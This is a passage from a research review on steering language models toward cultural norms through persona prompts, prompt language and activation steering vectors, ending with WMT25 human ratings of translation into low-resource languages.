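*Whose Norms?* (2026) fits this pattern less well. On average across its models, personas slightly improved the match for India and the United States but tended to worsen it for the United Kingdom and South Africa.

### Capability and the size of the gain

In Luther and Brown's study, GPT-5, the newest of the three models, gained most. Its distance from the six countries fell by 14%, compared with 6% for GPT-4 and 4% for GPT-4.1. GPT-4 still ended closest to the six countries because it started much closer. Tenzer and colleagues, by contrast, expect less capable models to respond more strongly, in which case older and smaller models should gain more.

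Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, offer a better comparison because they had models estimate how many people would choose each option instead of picking one. They used 144 questions from the World Values Survey and scored how well the estimates matched the real answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match. In the persona condition, the prompt told the model to answer as someone from the country in question. In the third condition, the prompt also included the real distribution of answers to five other questions.

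| Model | China, plain | China, persona | China, persona and examples | Germany, plain | Germany, persona | Germany, persona and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.782 | 0.785 | 0.815 | 0.799 | 0.819 | 0.835 |
| GPT-4 | 0.815 | 0.825 | 0.863 | 0.847 | 0.874 | 0.867 |
| GPT-5 | 0.835 | 0.895 | 0.900 | 0.883 | 0.913 | 0.898 |

The persona helped each newer model more than the last, even though the newer models started with better scores. For China, the gain was 0.003 for GPT-3.5, 0.010 for GPT-4 and 0.060 for GPT-5. For Germany, the gain rose less, from 0.020 to 0.030. Across all eight models in the study, those with higher starting scores tended to gain slightly more, with correlations of 0.45 for China and 0.25 for Germany.

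Adding the examples to the persona had a different effect. It improved GPT-3.5's score by 0.030 for China and 0.016 for Germany, while GPT-5's score rose by only 0.004 for China and fell by 0.015 for Germany. This difference between the models fits the earlier calculation with *k*, *p* and *q*, if the examples supply some of the knowledge that a weaker model lacks.

The training data of newer models may also include more text about the survey, whose results are public. Part of GPT-5's advantage could then come from memorizing the published figures, which would help little with writing an email.

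Comparisons of model sizes within one family are less clear. In Eren and colleagues' test, GPT-OSS 120B gained more than GPT-OSS 20B, but it started further away and both finished at about the same distance. Liu and colleagues found that prompting in Chinese or German worked better on larger Qwen2.5 models.

*Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how closely models matched human answers when given country personas, but it had no baseline without a persona, so its results cannot show which model the persona changed more. Across nine European and African countries, Mistral's 123-billion-parameter model was always closer to human answers than its 7-billion one. Llama's 70-billion model was always further away than its 8-billion one, and the larger Qwen model was closer for four countries and further for five. Size therefore seems to be a poor guide to how well a model imitates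 a country.

Wedgwood and colleagues also tested three smaller models built for particular languages. With the forecasting prompt, the Arabic model Jais-2-8B moved away from human answers (−0.022), while the four large models gained between 0.036 and 0.121 on the same countries. YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B gained 0.010 for Russia, less than any of the large models. Airavata, a Hindi model, gained 0.031 for India, about the same as Claude but far less than Gemini's 0.108. The small models did better with the persona prompt, where YandexGPT gained 0.020, slightly more than GPT-5.4 and Qwen.

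In these surveys, the stronger model more often gained more from a short cultural cue, which gives little support to the idea that less capable models respond more strongly. The small language-specific models also show that training focused on a language does not guarantee a better response to prompts about its speakers.

### The language of the prompt

The language of a prompt can act as a cultural cue. Liu and colleagues found that switching from English to a country's own language improved the fit in over 82% of 240 comparisons across eight models and ten countries. When the prompt named no country, switching to Chinese raised GPT-4's score for China from 0.815 to 0.853, a larger gain than the persona had produced. But in Wedgwood and colleagues' study, switching the language without naming a country made the fit slightly worse for three of the four models. The two studies used different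 models, languages and ways of answering, any of which could explain the disagreement.

If writing in Japanese is enough to make a model follow some Japanese conventions, its translations into Japanese already get that benefit in their scores under a plain prompt, and a cultural prompt can add less. The effect of a cultural prompt measured with English survey questions could therefore overstate its effect in translation.

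### How closely prompted answers resemble people's

A model's answers can move closer to a country's answers without becoming similar to them. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that prompts do not reliably make models represent a culture. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large to answer 180 questions as people from 15 countries. They divided the average distance between model and human answers by the average distance between the human answers of different countries.

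If the models had imitated people well, this ratio would have been about 1 or lower. It was 6.14 with a prompt adapted from earlier research and 1.94 with a software-optimised prompt that included examples. Even the best single model had ratios of 5.66 and 1.38. On a plot of all the answers, people's answers from different countries formed one cluster, and the models' answers were scattered outside it. People from another country were a better guide to a country's opinions than any of the models.

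The higher ratio, 6.14, may partly reflect a problem with the answer format. Khan and colleagues give 0.114 as the standard deviation of differences between countries, on a scale from 0 to 1. If two countries typically differ by about that much per question, a ratio of 6.14 puts the models about 0.7 away from people. Random answers would typically be only about 0.4 away from a national average near the middle of the scale. The models would then have done worse than chance, and a misread scale would explain that more easily than a lack of cultural knowledge. Examples would fix such a misreading, so the ratio of 1.94 is probably the better measure of how far the models fell short.

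Khan and colleagues also found that superficial changes to the questions affected the answers. Reversing the order of the options, or asking for an option's text instead of its number, often shifted the results by more than 0.114. In another test, GPT-4o's answers appeared to favor the lives of some nationalities over others when it had to choose between them. When it was also allowed to answer that it had no preference, it did so every time.

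The objection applies most strongly to treating a single score as a fixed property of a model. It applies less to the claim that cultural prompts have some average benefit, because the test had no plain condition and so did not measure the effect of steering. Models can move closer to a country and still remain far from it, as most did in the studies by Eren and colleagues and by Luther and Brown. Khan and colleagues accept that steering may work in specific circumstances and do not consider such evaluations fundamentally invalid.

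Other studies found more consistent results. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the answer options, each model's scores for different countries correlated with its original scores at 0.97 to 1.00, although this check used plain prompts. In *Jury Duty* (2026), six models that can process images rated pictures under Chinese and American personas. The personas moved none of the models in the wrong direction, and five of the six moved further towards Chinese raters than towards American ones. Adding detail to the persona beyond the name of the culture made almost no difference. That detail described a person rather than a set of norms, so the result does not show that an instructional prompt would add equally little.

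### Predicting one model's response from another's

The studies so far compare average gains. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, asked whether detailed knowledge of one model's responses helps to predict another's. Their prompts described a person, gave a situation and offered two options, A and B. The researchers changed one attribute at a time, such as religious belief or tolerance of risk, and measured the change in the log odds of choosing A:

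$$d = \ln\frac{P(A \mid \text{devout})}{P(B \mid \text{devout})} - \ln\frac{P(A \mid \text{not religious})}{P(B \mid \text{not religious})}$$

Zhou and colleagues measured the effects of 57 persona attributes on answers to 226 questions about opinions, decisions and social judgments. Each effect is a difference in log-odds. If a model chooses A with probability 73% for a devout person and 50% for one who is not religious, the effect is about 1 − 0 = 1.

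The study used seven pairs of open models, each with a base model trained only to predict text and a version that its developer had trained further to follow instructions. The further training usually made persona effects larger, but not evenly. In OLMo-3, it strengthened the effect for 157 of the 171 combinations of attribute and question type, but weakened the effect of gender on all three question types.

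In this study, a gain is the number by which training multiplies a persona effect. The researchers tried four ways of predicting an effect after training from *x*, the same effect in the base model. They fitted the unknown numbers on 181 questions and tested the predictions on the other 45.

| Method | Predicted effect | Fitted on the target model |
|---|---|---|
| Shared scaling | *g x* | one multiplier for all effects |
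| Borrowed gains, one amplitude | *β g*ₛ *x* | one multiplier, *β*, for another model's gains |
| Borrowed gains, two parameters | (*u* + *v g*ₛ) *x* | an overall level, *u*, and a weight, *v*, for another model's gains |
| Refitting | *g*ₜ *x* | a separate gain for each of the 171 combinations |

A hypothetical example shows how these differ. Suppose training tripled the effect of religion in the source model and left the effect of age unchanged, but doubled both in the target. Shared scaling predicts the target perfectly with a multiplier of 2. The borrowed gains are 3 and 1, and if the base effects are equal, the best single amplitude is 0.8, which gives 2.4 and 0.8. Neither equals 2, because a single amplitude keeps the source's 3-to-1 ratio. With two parameters, the researchers can set *v* to zero and *u* to 2, which is the same as shared scaling.

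Similarly, in the real data, borrowed gains with one amplitude predicted worse than shared scaling in 40 of the 42 possible transfers between the seven pairs, and significantly worse in 29. Adding a second parameter removed the significant losses but brought no significant benefit. The median improvement was 0.03 points, where 100 points would be perfect prediction of all the squared effects. One transfer into Qwen2.5 had looked significantly better, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers repeated the calculation with more precise arithmetic.

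OLMo-3 benefited most from the right pattern. Refitting improved its predictions by 3.1 points over shared scaling, while gains borrowed from the other six pairs lowered them by an average of 1.8 points with one amplitude and raised them by an average of 0.19 points with two parameters. Refitting was significantly better than every borrowed pattern. A method can therefore appear to transfer when the improvement comes entirely from adjusting it to the new model.

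The result of 40 out of 42 is less damaging than it sounds, because the refinement that failed to transfer was small. Shared scaling already captured between 62% and 79% of the squared effects, and even OLMo-3's own gains reduced the typical error by only about 4%. All these methods also start from effects measured in the target's own base model, which users of a closed model such as GPT-4.5 cannot obtain.

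In a simpler test from the same study, more relevant to someone choosing a prompt, Zhou and colleagues predicted one trained model's persona effects directly from another's, after fitting a single multiplier. The predictions captured 47% of the squared effects in the median case, with a range from 38% to 70%. The best prediction was from Tülu to Llama-3.1, which share a base model. One model's response to an attribute therefore partly predicts another's.

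That is a much closer match than Chlenski and colleagues found between the shifts that new system prompts caused in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Most of those prompts probably had little to do with the question, whereas a person's religion or tolerance of risk often clearly favors one option. Cultural cues may likewise affect different models most similarly when the norm is well known, such as addressing a Japanese superior by surname.

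All the models had between seven and nine billion parameters, so the study tests whether findings transfer between models of similar size, not from a strong model to a weak one. Its questions were also all in English, with two fixed answers.

### Changes of wording and longer prompts

Persona effects in a single model did not always hold when the prompt changed. After Zhou and colleagues reworded the template and described the person in the third person, newly fitted gains predicted significantly better in all six tested pairs than gains carried over with one amplitude. Changing only the worked examples in the prompt did less harm, and patterns often remained useful when the prompt placed the person in a different country. A finding about "a Japanese supervisor" might therefore be more likely to hold for a German supervisor than under a reworded prompt, though the country test covered only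 16 psychological and emotional attributes and values.

Other information in the prompt can also greatly weaken a cue's effect. When the researchers placed a single trait inside a long personal profile, its effect on the base models was 2% to 10% of its effect alone. They also measured how strongly the words "USA" or "India" influenced answers when the prompt included a preference relevant to the question. Further training reduced the country's relative influence in three models and increased it in one. The share of the effect due to the word "Japanese" could therefore differ from model to model in the Japanese email experiment, which combined several cues in one prompt.

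Zhou and colleagues then compared the models with real American survey answers. In six of eight comparisons, the version that responded more strongly to personas matched people worse. The more responsive version was always the one with further training, so responsiveness itself may not be the cause. Most of the problem was overconfidence, and adjusting the spread of each model's probabilities nearly removed it. The adjustment could not correct errors about which of two groups was more likely to agree with a statement. On a separate set of questions, the models identified the correct group 57% to 70% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and two halves of the human sample agreed 95% of the time.

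## Cultural steering by changing a model's internal activations

A cultural prompt changes only the text a model reads. Researchers who can run the model themselves can also change its activations directly by adding a steering vector while it generates text. Studies of these vectors may show that the method works in several models, that one vector works in several languages within a model, or that the effect is equally large in every model, but each of these claims needs its own evidence.

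### How a steering vector works

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers for the token, known as its activations. To make a cultural steering vector, researchers run the model on pairs of prompts that differ only in a cultural cue, such as the same question with and without "I live in Turkey". They record the activations at one layer, average them over each set of prompts, and subtract one average from the other:

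$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{h}(x_i^{+}) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{h}(x_i^{-}), \qquad \tilde{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{v}$$

Here **h**(*x*⁺) is the list of activations for a prompt with the cue, and **h**(*x*⁻) is the list for the same prompt without it. The topics of the questions largely cancel out because they are the same in both sets. While the model writes, the researchers add *α***v** to the activations at that layer, where *α* sets the strength, and the later layers use the changed activations. A negative *α* pushes the model away from the culture, and too large an *α* makes it produce nonsense.

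If a model had only two activations per token, and they averaged (3, 1) with the cue and (1, 2) without it, the steering vector would be the difference, (2, −1). Adding it at a strength of 0.5 would change activations of (0, 4) to (1, 3.5).

The contrast can involve translation style instead of a country. *Steering Large Language Models for Machine Translation Personalization* (2025) used 20 examples to make style vectors, subtracting activations for default machine translations from activations for human ones.

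### Moving a vector to another model

A steering vector made in one model is usually useless in another, because training arranges each model's activations differently and the lists of activations often differ in length. Suppose a second model also has two activations and holds the same information as the first, but in the opposite order. The first model's vector for Turkey is (2, −1), so the second's would be (−1, 2). These vectors have a cosine similarity of −0.8, so adding the first model's vector to the second model would push it away from Turkish answers.

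Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, added steering vectors from Llama 2 7B directly to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, and vice versa. The two models' activation vectors have the same length. The test used two-option questions about seven behaviours, such as flattering the user. Before steering, the average probability of the targeted answer ranged from 20% to 82%. With the other model's vector, it was between 44% and 56% in 13 of 14 cases, so the models were close to choosing at random.

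Researchers can convert a vector by running both models on the same texts and fitting a linear map between their activations:

$$\mathbf{h}_B \approx M\,\mathbf{h}_A + \mathbf{b} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathbf{v}_B = M\,\mathbf{v}_A$$

The constant **b** disappears because a steering vector is a difference between two averages. In the two-number example, *M* would simply swap the numbers.

Huang and colleagues first fitted their maps on the texts they used to make the vectors. Converted happiness vectors raised the rated happiness of answers by an average of 3.4 points on a ten-point scale, slightly more than the models' own vectors did. But with fewer texts than dimensions, a map can reproduce the second model's activations on those texts exactly, so the converted vector is just a recombination of that model's own activations. When the researchers fitted the maps on texts about other concepts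 instead, the average gain was only 1.3 points.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, avoided this problem by fitting maps on 12,800 neutral texts. They used these maps to convert vectors for truthfulness and positive sentiment between a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model. They then compared each converted vector with the receiving model's own vector, at strengths that disturbed predictions on unrelated text equally. The converted vectors had 44% to 93% of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors.

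The steering strength also has to change between models. According to Sadeghi and Becker's figures, a typical activation varied by roughly 0.1 in the Llama model and 60 to 80 in the Gemma model, so an addition that overwhelms the Llama model could be negligible in the Gemma model.

They also transferred probes, which only detect a concept, between models. Converted probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance accuracy of the model's own probes, and in 11 of 12 tests they kept more of their performance than the steering vectors did. Two models can therefore represent a concept similarly and still respond less similarly to steering, although some of the loss may come from imperfect maps between the models.

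Converted vectors have worked across large differences in model size. *VERS* (2026) took a vector that shortens reasoning from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and transferred it to others with up to 235 billion, but tuned its strength for each. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with vectors from two smaller versions, with similar effects in most cases. In models that process both images and text, *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) found that mapping emotion vectors from one model to another made them work between models whose own vectors were almost unrelated, but did not help every pair.

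None of these experiments converted a cultural vector. A vector for deference to a Japanese supervisor might work as well after conversion as one for happiness does, but it might also depend on details that a map fitted on general text would not capture.

### Answers with and without a stated country

When GPT-4o was asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, it answered orange, the usual colour in America. When the question specified Japan, it correctly answered green. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues measured how often this happens in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2026, first released in 2025). They asked seven models questions in English, Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali, each with one American and one local answer, such as which of two names is more likely "here".

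Each model answered two versions of the questions. The first was in English and included "I live in" and the country. The second was in the local language and named no country. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose the local answer with the first version than with the second. For the United States, both versions were in English.

| Model | Bangladesh | France | Russia | Turkey | United States |
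|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 8B | 68 | 28 | 13 | 24 | 16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | 57 | 53 | 23 | 44 | 16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46 | 32 | 47 | 20 | 39 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11 | 25 | 9 | 11 | 43 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27 | 34 | 39 | 38 | 35 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 18 | 24 | 16 | 23 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 12 | 10 | 7 | 34 |

Every model gave more local answers when the prompt named the country. Adding a subtler hint to the question, a single local word such as the name of a dish or currency, cut the average gap from 28 points to 15.

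The gap was smaller in the larger Llama and Gemma models, which seems to support Tenzer and colleagues' guess that less capable models respond more strongly to cultural cues. But the comparison changes the language as well as the cue, and small models may understand Bengali or Turkish less well. In the United States column, where the language stays the same, the gap was slightly smaller in the larger Gemma model but slightly bigger in the larger Llama model. GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the city questions and 32% of the name questions when they included no cultural context, which probably inflates its gap.

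Naming the country in the prompt also made longer answers more alike. Veselovsky and colleagues had five models write 30 stories for each of 24 prompts and compared the stories' embeddings. Average similarity rose by 0.025 to 0.031 for the four Llama and Gemma models but by only 0.007 for GPT-4o, which is about the size of the standard errors. A language model used as a judge also rated the stories as more stereotypical when the prompt named the country. The side effects of a cultural prompt can therefore also differ between models.

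### One vector in several languages

Veselovsky and colleagues then tested whether a steering vector could make a model give local answers to questions that don't name a country. All their steering experiments used Gemma 2 9B. They made vectors from questions with and without the country named, and added them to the model's activations as it answered. The table shows the share of local answers with vectors made only from questions about people's names.

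| Test | No country named | Names vector | Country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 55% | 77% | 91% |
| Cities | 47% | 90% | 100% |
| CulturalBench | 74% | 80% | 88% |
| Questions written by OpenAI's o1-preview | 48% | 62% | 84% |

The names vector also worked on cities, so it didn't just make Turkish names more likely. It closed about 80% of the gap on cities but only about 40% on each of the two broader tests, and the gain on CulturalBench was not much larger than its standard error. The name and city tests also mostly require a model to recognise a country, which is easier than knowing how people there behave.

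Vectors made from English prompts also worked in other languages. They raised the share of local answers from 53% to 79% for Russia, from 56% to 76% for Turkey and from 63% to 74% for Bangladesh. The rise for France, from 55% to 61%, was small compared with the standard errors.

The researchers also averaged the vectors for every culture except the one they were testing. This "universal" vector raised the share of local answers by about 9 points on average, compared with 16 for a vector made for the culture itself. A follow-up test with options from several cultures showed a similar improvement, which suggests that the vector does more than steer the model away from the American option.

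Steering kept more variety in the stories than naming the country did. Across the five languages, average similarity was 0.331 without any cue, 0.338 with steering and 0.372 with the country named. But steering lowered scores on general tests, by 2 to 4 points on MMLU and 8 to 11 points on TruthfulQA.

This is good evidence that cultural vectors can work across languages within Gemma 2 9B, but it does not show that they do so in other models. Some wider evidence comes from vectors that represent a language instead of a culture. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) tested three models in 19 languages and found that vectors transferred between related languages, although some transfers between tasks failed. *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering* (2025) found that transfer worked less well between languages that a model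 represented more differently. A vector made from Japanese prompts may therefore work less well for Khmer than for a language that the model represents more like Japanese.

### One method in several models

*DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) tested steering on six Qwen and Aya models for a competition about everyday life in different countries. Each steering vector was the average of activations over sentences in one language minus the average for other languages. The best gains for single combinations of language and region were about 1.5 percentage points, and some combinations got worse. The gain averaged over regions was always below half a point.

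The best layer differed between models and often between prompts. On multiple-choice questions with a prompt that named the region, it was layer 2 for Qwen2.5-72B, layer 25 for Qwen2.5-7B and layer 14 for Aya Expanse 8B. With a generic prompt, it was layer 8 for Qwen2.5-7B. The team chose layer 26 of Qwen2.5-72B for its competition entry after tests on development data, so the best setting did not carry over to new questions even for the same model. When researchers try this many layers and strengths, some will look good by chance.

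Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect on Qwen2.5-72B, so the steering vectors carried some relevant information. But they carried more information about language than about culture. North and South Korea shared one vector, as did Mexico, Ecuador and Spain. The team used a Malay vector for Chinese in Singapore, and a vector for Kabyle, a Berber language, for Algerian Arabic. Veselovsky and colleagues found that vectors made by subtracting English prompts from their translations worked less well than vectors based on a stated country. The small gains are therefore weak evidence against cultural steering in general.

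Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, made vectors from values instead. They turned survey questions into 600 dilemmas, such as whether a company should replace religious holidays with elective ones, and measured the probability of each of two responses. Each vector pointed along one of the two axes of the map that Tao and colleagues used, such as from traditional to secular values. Dang and colleagues tuned the steering layers and strength for each model and compared the results with survey data from Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam.

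The vectors shifted the answers of all three models, but Gemma-3-4B moved the most and Llama-3.2-3B moved little. Combining a vector with a country prompt brought all three models closer to the survey data on average than either method alone. However, the improvement was not significant for Gemma on Denmark, even though Gemma was the most steerable model.

Steering also changed values that the researchers had not targeted. With a vector alone, movement along the other axis was 72% to 81% as large as movement along the intended one. The two axes are also correlated across real countries (*r* = 0.47), so the models may have learned a real pattern, but this side effect still makes precise control difficult. A vector meant to make an email more formal might similarly make it more apologetic.

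Dang and colleagues then gave the models 1,000 general-knowledge questions, and the table shows the share they answered correctly. The country prompt is the more detailed of the two they tried. For the last column, they made the vector with that prompt in place.

| Model | No steering | Country prompt | Vector | Vector and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.585 | 0.598 | 0.561 | 0.567 |
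| Qwen-3-4B | 0.734 | 0.719 | 0.707 | 0.704 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.608 | 0.562 | 0.564 | 0.530 |

Gemma's score fell the most, but the drop to 0.530 came from using the vector and the prompt together. The prompt alone lowered the score as much as the vector alone did. Three models are too few to establish that more steerable models lose more, and Gemma may simply have been steered more strongly.

These results are evidence that steering works in several models, but the size of its effects differs between them. To steer a new model, a developer would have to make a new vector, or at least convert an old one, and then search again for the best layer and strength.

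### Missing knowledge and unused knowledge

A steering vector can probably raise only *p*, the share of known norms that a model applies, and not *k*, the share of norms it knows, because one vector holds far too little information to teach a model new customs. If steering brings out accurate details that the model normally leaves out, the model must already have learned them.

In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Individual features are often easier to interpret than individual activations. In Gemma 2 9B, for example, one feature responded to olives and olive oil and was common to Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey.

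Khanuja and colleagues ran 4,334 statements about 22 countries through three models and selected the features that were most informative about which country a statement described. For each country, they subtracted the other countries' average feature values from that country's average and converted the result into a steering vector. They then compared stories the models wrote when steered only by the vector to stories they wrote after the prompt "I am from" and the country's name.

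Two language models judged the stories, and a story won only if both preferred it. For Gemma 2 9B, the steered stories won 48% of comparisons on faithfulness to the culture and lost 24%, and they won 53% and lost 17% on the rarity of their cultural details. Stories made with both the vector and the prompt won 55% on faithfulness and 59% on rarity against the prompt alone. The model therefore seems to have learned many cultural details that naming a country does not bring out.

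The method of choosing the steering strength may have favoured steering. For each country, the researchers took the smallest strength at which the steered stories scored higher than the prompted ones and remained fluent. If they used the same stories for the final comparison, some of steering's higher scores resulted from this selection. No one from the 22 countries rated the stories, so an invented custom could have been mistaken for a rare one.

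The results also varied by country. Steering alone won 19 of 25 faithfulness comparisons for Thailand and lost 3. For Egypt it won 5 and lost 11, and for Israel it won 5 and lost 10. Adding the country's name to the prompt reversed both results, to 13 wins and 5 losses for Egypt and 9 wins and 6 losses for Israel. The researchers suggest that the vectors for these countries contained relevant knowledge but did not identify the country clearly enough.

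Steering helped Gemma 2 9B more than the smaller Gemma 2 2B. On rarity, the smaller model won only 37% of comparisons and lost 29%. This result, like most of the survey results, suggests that stronger models can gain more from cultural steering because they have more unused knowledge.

Prompts sometimes work better than vectors. In *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, Manev (2026) tried to make Gemma 3 12B answer English questions as it would in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. Persona prompts worked best overall. Vectors moved the answers in the right direction in eight of nine tests, but German and Spanish needed late layers and strong steering, while Bulgarian needed weaker steering. In Veselovsky and colleagues' two-option tests, naming the country also worked better than steering every time. Vectors may have an advantage mainly in longer texts, where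 a model can add detail rather than just identify the right country.

All 22 countries in Khanuja and colleagues' study are well documented, because the researchers kept only those with at least 500 statements in their source data. The finding that models have unused cultural knowledge may therefore not hold for cultures that appear little in their training data. *DiSCo* (2026) found that mentioning a location in the prompt had the weakest effects for places such as Northern Nigeria, Ethiopia and Assam in all six model families. A steering vector cannot supply missing knowledge of such cultures, but an instructional prompt could.

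## Evaluations of translation into and out of low-resource languages

Cultural steering can only help if a model can write the target language. That is a safe assumption for Japanese but not for many smaller languages. Some of the best evidence of this comes from WMT, an annual conference on machine translation. Its organisers collect translations from many systems and pay bilingual people to rate them.

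### Human ratings from 2025

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) compared 60 systems. Human raters evaluated about 18 systems in each of 16 translation directions. In 14 of these, they marked the errors in each passage and then scored it from 0 to 100. Most passages were a paragraph or longer, and the organisers deliberately chose difficult news, speech and social media texts. The table shows the average scores of three leading models of the time and of human translators.

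| From English into | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 | Human translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian | 90.3 | 87.9 | 85.6 | 87.3 |
| Chinese | 83.8 | 84.0 | 86.9 | 82.1 |
| Japanese | 85.8 | 83.7 | 79.3 | 89.2 |
| Serbian (Cyrillic) | 94.2 | 92.5 | 90.0 | 88.7 |
| Estonian | 78.8 | 72.2 | 53.0 | 83.1 |
| Icelandic | 77.6 | 68.0 | 47.8 | 87.5 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 60.6 | 77.0 | 55.7 | 78.5 |
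| Bhojpuri | 94.9 | 82.8 | 83.2 | 92.6 |
| Maasai | 9.8 | not rated | 7.7 | 9.6 |

Each language had its own raters, as in the study of marketing emails, so comparing models within one language is safer than comparing languages. The three models were within 7 points of each other in each of the first four languages, but 26 points apart in Estonian and 30 in Icelandic. Someone who tested them only on Japanese would have concluded that they translate about equally well, which is far from true for Icelandic.

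The gap is even wider for weaker systems. UvA-MT, an entry from the University of Amsterdam, scored 4 points below Gemini in Ukrainian (86.4) but 47 points below it in Icelandic (30.6).

Kocmi and colleagues describe Bhojpuri and Maasai as the two lowest-resource languages in the test, but their results were very different. Gemini's Bhojpuri translations scored higher than the human ones. Bhojpuri is closely related to Hindi and uses the same script, so models may be able to use what they learned from Hindi. Even so, Bhojpuri scores varied widely between models. Gemma 3 27B scored 56.0, while Shy-hunyuan-MT scored 1.7, compared with 88.2 in Chinese.

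In Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, no system reached a score of 10, and neither did the human translations. Kocmi and colleagues conclude that the systems' translations are largely unusable. They may be right, but the low human scores mean that something probably went wrong with the test. The human translators may have done poor work, or the raters may have misunderstood the task or spoken a different variety of Maasai. Raters marked only about 1.4 errors per passage in Maasai, compared with 4.9 in Icelandic, where scores were much higher. The Maasai raters seem to have rejected whole passages instead of marking individual mistakes.

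All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may have narrowed some of these gaps. *Out of Parameters, Saved by Syntax* (2026) still describes the best current models as unable to translate one of the rarest languages, Owens Valley Paiute, which is indigenous to California. It makes the same claim about another, Kalamang, a language of Indonesian New Guinea, but bases it on scores from 2024.

### Reading a language and writing it

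WMT25 used source texts only in English, Czech and Japanese, so it did not test translation out of low-resource languages. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) looked at both directions. It describes a family of translation models, built at Meta, that covers more than 1,600 languages.

They sort languages by how many texts with translations they could find, most of them single sentences. A language with fewer than a million such texts is low-resource, a threshold they took from an earlier Meta project, No Language Left Behind. A language with fewer than 40,000, roughly a Bible translation plus one other source, is extremely low-resource. High-resource languages have more than 50 million.

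Alastruey and colleagues kept the million-text threshold because translation quality changed clearly around it. However, they checked this with one of their own models, on Bible verses, using an automatic metric that may be unreliable for rare languages. They also found that some languages did well despite having fewer than a thousand translated texts, probably because they resemble a high-resource language, as Bhojpuri resembles Hindi.

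The researchers had existing models translate Bible verses from English into 1,560 languages. Many models could interpret a language but not write it, and their output often did not even remotely resemble the target language. The new models reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. They achieve what the researchers call "non-trivial" performance when translating from 1,600 languages, but only about 1,200 when translating into them. Non-trivial performance is still well below the quality someone would need for an email to a supervisor.

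Probability theory helps to explain why writing is harder. Let *x* be the source text and *y* a possible translation. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(y\mid x) = \frac{P(x\mid y)\,P(y)}{P(x)}$$

*P*(*y*) measures how plausible *y* is as a text in the target language, and *P*(*x* | *y*) measures how well *y* accounts for the source. Language models don't calculate these terms separately, but the formula shows what a translator has to know.

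Suppose a model translating a Khmer email into English recognises the words for "need", "two more days" and "report", but not the word for "finish". It has learned enough English to assign "I need two more days to finish the report" a far higher probability than most other sentences with those words. When translating the same sentence into Khmer, the model can interpret the English perfectly, but it has to produce the Khmer verb, its spelling, the word order and the right pronoun for a supervisor. It therefore depends on a *P*(*y*) for Khmer that it has learned poorly.

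Small gaps in knowledge also add up over a sentence. If a model has an independent 95% chance of getting each word right, it writes a 20-word sentence without a mistake only 36% of the time. At 99% per word, it does so 82% of the time. A model reading a language can often guess one unknown word from the others, but a model writing in it has to produce every word.

A model's fluency in English can also hide its mistakes. A model that guesses wrong about the meaning of a Khmer sentence can still produce good English. Translations out of low-resource languages may therefore look more accurate than they are, especially to people who can't read the source.

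This asymmetry matters for cultural steering because politeness often depends on exact forms. A model might recognise the deference in a Khmer email and convey it in English, but be unable to write with the same deference in Khmer. The English source may not help much either. Alastruey and colleagues note that English has few markers of formality and that "you" does not show whether it refers to one person or several. They therefore told their professional translators who the people in a text were and what register and tone to use, which is much the same information as an audience-targeted prompt provides.

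### Kinds of failure

The table gives an invented example of each of five failures. In each, a user asked for a Khmer translation of "Could I have until Thursday to finish the report? The sales figures came in late." The examples are in English for readability.

| Failure | Example | Would a sender who reads only English notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong language | An accurate translation into Thai | Only by recognising the script |
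| Copied source text | "Could I have until Thursday" stays in English | Yes |
| Omission | The second sentence is missing | Perhaps, from the length |
| Invented content | "I am sorry for my mistake" appears at the end | Probably not |
| Fluent text with the wrong meaning | "Could you finish the report by Thursday?" | No |

Output in the wrong language is the clearest difference between low-resource and high-resource directions. In WMT25, systems asked for Maasai often wrote Swahili, which many Maasai people speak but which is from a different language family. Systems asked for Marathi sometimes wrote partly or mostly in Hindi, and some Kannada translations contained the script used for Hindi. In these cases the model switched to a language with more training text.

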